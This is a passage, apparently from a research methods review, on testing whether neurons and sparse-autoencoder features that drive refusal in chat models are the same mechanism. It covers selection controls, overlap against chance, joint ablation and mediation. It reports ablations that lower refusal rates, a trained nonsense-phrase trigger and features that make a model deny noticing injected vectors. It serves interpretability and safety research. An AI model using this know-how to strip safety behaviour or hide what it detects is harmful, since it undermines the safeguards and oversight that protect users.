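| Test on prompts that played no part in the selection | Established practice |
| Select neurons and features on different prompts, without a refusal direction | Proposal |
| Compare weights, then activations | Established for features in general, but not for safety features |
| Convert the features to the neurons that drive them, and compare the overlap with chance | Proposal |
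| Ablate the neurons and features together | Established for components of one kind; a proposal for neurons with features |
| Patch the neurons while freezing the features | Mediation analysis is established; this use is a proposal |
| Repeat with dictionaries trained from several seeds | Established for features; a proposal for this comparison |

### Selecting the neurons and features

The neuron and feature searches should use the same checkpoint of a chat model but different harmful requests. If they used the same requests, their results could agree because of quirks in those requests. Both sets should then be tested on a third group of requests, ideally from a collection that neither search used. Li and Subramani similarly selected circuits on 1,000 examples per task and tested them on 200 others.

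The measure of refusal should be continuous, because an intervention can make refusal less likely without preventing it. Researchers could use the log-odds of refusal, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model refuses. They could approximate this by the difference in log probability between typical complete refusals and typical complete answers. They should also judge the model's own full responses, because that difference can fall when only the wording of the refusal changes.

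Neither search should use a refusal direction, because that alone can make the two sets look alike. The searches could instead apply the same attribution method to both kinds of unit, or use unrelated rules, such as the change in activation during safety training for neurons and the difference in firing rate that Joad and colleagues used for features. Agreement between unrelated rules would be stronger evidence that the sets correspond, but a disagreement could come from the rules alone. When Li and Subramani applied two attribution methods to the same neurons, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.16, which for two sets of equal size means that they share 28 per cent of their members. Applying both rules to both kinds of unit would show how much of a disagreement comes from the rule and how much from the unit.

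Statistical significance is not enough to select a unit. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, a defence that sets safety neurons to the values they normally take on harmful prompts, compared every neuron's activation on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They report that the two distributions differ on almost every neuron, so they kept only a fixed number of the neurons that separated the prompts best. To protect the model's general abilities and avoid needless refusals, they first excluded neurons that were also strongly active on ordinary tasks, using the ratio

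ρ = (μ_u − μ_s) / (μ_h − μ_s)

Here μ_h, μ_s and μ_u are a neuron's average activations on harmful prompts, harmless prompts and exam questions. A neuron that averages 5 on harmful prompts, 1 on harmless ones and 4 on exam questions has a ρ of 0.75. This is above their cutoff of 0.5, so they would discard it as a general-purpose neuron. The same formula works for features, but it measures activity, not causal effect. Swain and Dutta point out that selecting features by their activity can miss safety features that some prompts suppress. Recording ρ for each unit would be safer than discarding units because of it.

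The method for breaking ties can also affect the measured overlap. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to choose steps in mathematical proofs. The most important attention heads in two of these models overlapped heavily when a fixed rule decided between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random. Feature searches may be especially prone to this problem because most features are inactive on any given prompt, so many can tie at zero.

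### Comparing weights and activations

Researchers can start by comparing weights, which takes little compute. They should continue testing even if the weights don't match, because a feature may combine several neurons. Next, they should compare activations on both harmful requests and ordinary text.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a useful measure of agreement in activity. It pairs each learned feature with its best-correlated counterpart in a set of known features, then calculates an F1 score, which combines how often the counterpart is active when the feature is with how often the feature is active when the counterpart is. If a neuron is active on 1.2 per cent of tokens, including all of the 0.1 per cent where a feature is active, the AUC is 0.99 but the F1 score is only 0.15. Comparing the two scores identifies a feature that covers only a small part of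 a neuron's activity.

### Overlap, containment and chance

Before researchers can count the overlap, they must convert the features to neurons. For an SAE feature j in the residual stream, the direct contribution of an earlier neuron i is

D_ij = average over harmful prompts of (a_i − ā_i)(w_down,i · e_j)

where e_j is the feature's encoder vector and ā_i is the neuron's average activation on harmless prompts. Subtracting ā_i removes neurons that drive the feature equally on every prompt. Researchers can then weight D_ij by each feature's effect on refusal, add up the results for each neuron, and keep the highest-ranked neurons. For a transcoder feature, the relevant neurons are those in the same layer, and the decoder vector replaces e_j because the feature imitates that layer's output.

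This conversion ignores indirect effects through intermediate layers. It also leaves out attention, so researchers should report what share of each feature's input the neurons supply. To check the result, they can test whether ablating the listed neurons reduces the features' activation more than ablating random neurons does.

Suppose a model has 352,000 neurons, about as many as Llama 2 7B. The neuron search selects 20,000, and the converted feature list contains 352. If the two lists were unrelated, they would share on average

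20,000 × 352 / 352,000 = 20 neurons

Now suppose that all 352 neurons are among the 20,000. The neuron search has found every neuron on the feature list, but the Jaccard similarity is only 352 / 20,000, or 0.018, which looks like almost complete disagreement. Jaccard similarity can't be high when one list is 57 times as long as the other.

Containment, the share of the smaller list that also appears in the larger one, avoids this problem. In this example it is 100 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent expected by chance. This comparison is needed because containment is easy to inflate: a list of every neuron in the model would contain any other list. If the lists shared 60 neurons, containment would be 17 per cent, three times the chance level. Random lists of these sizes would usually share 12 to 28 neurons, so an overlap of 60 would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even so, 83 per cent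 of the neurons that drive the features would be missing from the neuron list.

A simple random baseline can also be too low. If both lists came entirely from the last quarter of the layers, they would be drawn from only 88,000 neurons, and the overlap expected by chance would be 80. Compared with the 20 expected across all layers, that would look like four times the chance overlap, even though the lists had only their depth in common. Random neurons should therefore match the selected ones in layer, and preferably also in typical activation, because many selection rules favour highly active neurons. Sheng and Fu found that the overlap between some of their circuits was close to a random baseline, which they could not have learned from the raw figures alone.

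Researchers should also rerun each search with new prompts and random seeds, then compare the overlap between the neuron set and the feature set with the agreement between runs of the same search.

Repeating the feature search also requires training new SAEs, since two SAEs trained with different seeds may share fewer than half of their features. Converting their features to neurons makes the SAEs easier to compare, because the neurons stay the same. If every SAE leads back to a similar list of neurons, the different features have the same source in the model. If the lists change with the seed, one SAE's agreement or disagreement with the neuron search is weak evidence about the model.

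### Joint ablation

A neuron set and a feature set can overlap substantially yet affect refusal differently, or belong to one pathway without overlapping. Ablating both sets together helps to distinguish these cases. Suppose that ablating either set alone lowers the refusal score by 3 on a logit scale.

If the joint effect is near 3, the two sets probably belong to one pathway. For example, the neurons may activate the features, so ablating the features has no further effect once the neurons are off. A joint effect near 6 suggests separate pathways whose contributions add up. An effect well above 6, such as 9, suggests that each set partly takes over when the other is ablated. A value between 3 and 6 suggests that the pathways partly overlap.

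The logit scale matters because separate pathways can look like backups for each other when researchers add up changes in refusal rates. If the log-odds of refusal start at 5, two separate effects that each lower the log-odds by 3 reduce the refusal rate by about 11 percentage points individually but by about 72 points together.

Saturation causes the opposite error. Suppose the score can fall by only 3.5, at which point the model complies fully. Two separate pathways that each lower the score by 3 would then lower it by only 3.5 together, close to the 3 expected from a single pathway. Researchers can detect this by checking whether a stronger intervention lowers the score further. They can also hold each set halfway between its normal and ablated values. If effects are proportional, each intervention alone lowers the score by 1.5. Together they lower it by 3 if the pathways are separate,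 which is within the 3.5 limit. If the neurons fully control the features, holding the neurons halfway already brings the features halfway, so the joint effect remains 1.5.

Even without saturation, two sets that carry different signals can have a joint effect near 3. Refusal may require both signals, such as recognition of harm and a separate signal to decline. Removing either would then prevent the refusal, and removing both would have no further effect. A joint effect near 6 is also ambiguous, because a partly shared pathway lowers the total, a partial backup raises it, and the two can cancel.

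When a feature is in the same layer as the neurons, it is better to compare the vectors that the two separate ablations remove from the layer's output than to rely on the joint effect. Researchers often ablate a transcoder feature by subtracting its contribution from the MLP's output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of how Gemma 3 27B detects vectors that researchers add to its residual stream, used a version of this method. If the feature is a copy of a neuron, ablating the neuron already removes that contribution, and subtracting the feature removes it again. The joint effect could then be near 6 even though the neuron and the feature are the same thing.

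The value used to replace an ablated unit's activation also matters. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made pairs of equally large circuits by altering known ones, then checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced more of the model's answers on new prompts. On four tasks in pretrained language models, the worse circuit scored higher in 4 to 8 per cent of pairs when they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, and in 19 to 53 per cent when they used zeros. The comparison somewhat favours activations from other prompts, because they also used these to decide which circuit was better. Still, a small difference in faithfulness is weak evidence that neurons explain refusal better than features, or the reverse.

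Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the unusual inputs a circuit receives when most of the model around it is replaced. Restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases. Joint ablation changes much less of the model, which should reduce this problem. Researchers should still replace activations in both sets the same way, such as with their averages on harmless prompts, and check whether another replacement method gives the same result. They should also leave the reconstruction error in place when they ablate features, as Li and Subramani did, so that the effect comes only from the chosen features.

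### Mediation

If the neurons and features belong to one pathway, the neurons' effect should pass through the features. To test this, a researcher runs the model on a harmful request and patches in the neurons' activations from a harmless one. Suppose this lowers the refusal score by 4.0. The researcher then repeats the patch but freezes the features, holding them at their original values from the harmful request. If the score now falls by only 1.0, the share of the effect that passes through the features is

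(4.0 − 1.0) / 4.0 = 75%

The remaining 25 per cent of the neurons' effect does not pass through the features. A share near zero would suggest that the features have little to do with how these neurons affect refusal, if the features come later in the model. A negative share would mean that the features normally counteract part of the neurons' effect.

The test can work only if the frozen features come after the patched neurons in the model's computation. Neurons in layer 20 can't change features in layer 12 on the same text, so freezing those features would have no effect, and the share of the neurons' effect attributed to them would be zero. The same problem arises with a transcoder feature in the neurons' own layer, because it is computed from the layer's input and not from its neurons. Even a feature that perfectly copied a neuron would appear to mediate none of that neuron's effect. When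 both sets are spread over many layers, researchers can choose one layer at a time, patch the neurons before it and freeze the SAE features at that layer. They should also run the test in reverse, by ablating early features and freezing later neurons.

The reconstruction error matters because a patch can change the residual stream in ways that no feature represents. Suppose freezing the features leaves an effect of 1.0, and freezing the reconstruction error as well reduces it to 0.2. Most of the remaining effect then passes through something the dictionary has missed, and a better dictionary might raise the 75 per cent. The error may be large. In the SAEs that Li and Subramani used for Gemma 2 2B, the share of variance left unexplained on their prompts ranged from 6 per cent in the first layer to 53 per cent in layer 22.

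Freezing many features can also block an effect just by holding most of the residual stream fixed. A control should freeze the same number of other active features that the patch changes by similar amounts. If the control alone reduced the effect from 4.0 to 2.0, the 75 per cent figure would be much weaker evidence of correspondence.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* comes close to such a test, although for a different behaviour. It identified late "gate" features that make the model deny noticing an added vector, and earlier features that suppress the gates when a vector is present. Ablating the early features roughly doubled the main gate's activation, while ablating control features had little effect. Ablating the top gates changed how often the model reported the added vector. These experiments support the links from early features to gates and from gates to reports, but do not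 measure how much of the early features' effect passes through the gates. Measuring this would require ablating the early features while freezing the gates.

### Controls in a study of vision-language models

The tests above depend on how well the neuron and feature sets were selected. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) shows how to select safety neurons with careful controls. The study examined whether the same neurons produce refusals of harmful text and harmful images in ten models that handle both, with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

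One study first compared harmful requests that a model refused with harmless ones that it answered. A linear probe narrowed about a million units to roughly 2,000 candidates. The study then tested up to 500 of these by patching them one at a time, replacing each unit's activation with its average on harmless requests. A unit's effect was the average fall, over 250 harmful requests, in the probability that the response began like a refusal.

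Changing any neuron can alter the output slightly, so Li, Zhang and colleagues patched 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool in the same way. They drew more controls from layers with more candidates. A candidate's score was

Z = (candidate's effect − controls' average effect) / controls' standard deviation

When researchers test hundreds of candidates, some will pass by chance. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore adjusted the results with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted neurons below 5 per cent. Their calculation assumes that the control effects follow a normal distribution. If a few ordinary neurons have unusually large effects, the true share could exceed 5 per cent.

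To find backups, they fixed the accepted neurons at their average activations on harmless inputs and repeated the whole search, for three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38 to 78 per cent of the final set. Some of the later neurons may not be backups, because each round tested only the highest-ranked candidates, and a neuron accepted in the second round may not have been tested in the first. Comparing a neuron's effect before and after fixing the first set would show whether it is a backup.

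The final sets contained 48 to 130 neurons per model. Ablating them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same collections, and by 2 to 21 points on requests from another collection. To check whether the neurons control the decision to refuse or only the wording of refusals, the researchers compared the drop in refusals identified by a judge with the drop in typical refusal phrases. In Gemma 4 31B, the drop in judged refusals was 9% as large as the drop in phrases on one collection, but 97% as large on another. The same neurons can therefore seem to control mostly wording or mostly decisions, depending on the requests.

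The same procedure found at most nine neurons per model for harmful images, and ablating them had no consistent effect on new data. This comparison is useful because both searches used the same standard of evidence. A comparison of neurons and features should also use the same standard for both, with control features that match the candidates in layer and in how often they fire. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not study learned features. They also counted the outputs of W_gate and W_up as separate units, so their results would have to be converted to whole neurons.

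### Models with known mechanisms

Before applying these tests to refusal, researchers should check them on models whose circuits are already known. *InterpBench* (2024) offers 86 such models, all small transformers. It compiles simple programs into transformers, then trains more realistic models to use the same circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components in 84 of these circuits. Each model performs a single algorithmic task, and none refuses requests. About two components per circuit also seems too coarse for checking a list of individual neurons.

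*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from features that are correlated, hierarchical and in superposition. The standard version has 16,384 features, and researchers know exactly when each is active. But the activations do not come from a language model, so there are no neurons to compare and no behaviour to change.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations fairly well without learning the right features, so a mismatch between its features and a neuron set could be due to errors in the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the SAE types tested explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data.

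The closest example for safety comes from Yu, Fu and colleagues, who trained a model to give a fixed refusal whenever a prompt began with a nonsense phrase. The trigger and the response are known, but the mechanism could be anywhere in the trained weights, so there is no independent list of the correct neurons.

A better benchmark could train a refusal into a known set of neurons. Researchers would pick a few hundred neurons at random, freeze all other weights, and train only those neurons to make the model refuse requests that contain a harmless code word. They would then train a dictionary on the altered model and run both searches without using the list of chosen neurons. This seems feasible, since training random units has produced much of the improvement from safety training in at least one model. The list would leave out the existing units that the chosen neurons rely on to recognise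 the code word and to turn their output into a refusal, but a search that missed most of the chosen neurons would clearly have failed.

### What each outcome would support

| Outcome | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Weights and activations match closely, and ablations have similar effects | Many of the features are copies of single neurons |
| Few weights match, but the converted lists overlap about as much as repeated neuron searches do | The features combine the same neurons |
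| Overlap is no greater than for random neurons from the same layers, the joint effect is near the sum, and there is little mediation | Separate pathways |
| The joint effect is near the larger single effect, without saturation, and most of the neurons' effect passes through the features | One pathway, with the neurons upstream |
| The joint effect is near the larger single effect, without saturation, but there is little mediation in either direction | Two different signals that refusal needs together |
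| The joint effect is well above the sum, and one set contributes more after the other is ablated | Backups |
| Much of the neurons' effect passes through the reconstruction error | An incomplete dictionary |
| The result changes with the dictionary's seed | No firm conclusion about the model |
| Both sets change the opening words but not the judged decision | Shared control of wording |
| Both sets do similar damage to unrelated tasks | General-purpose units, even if the two sets correspond |
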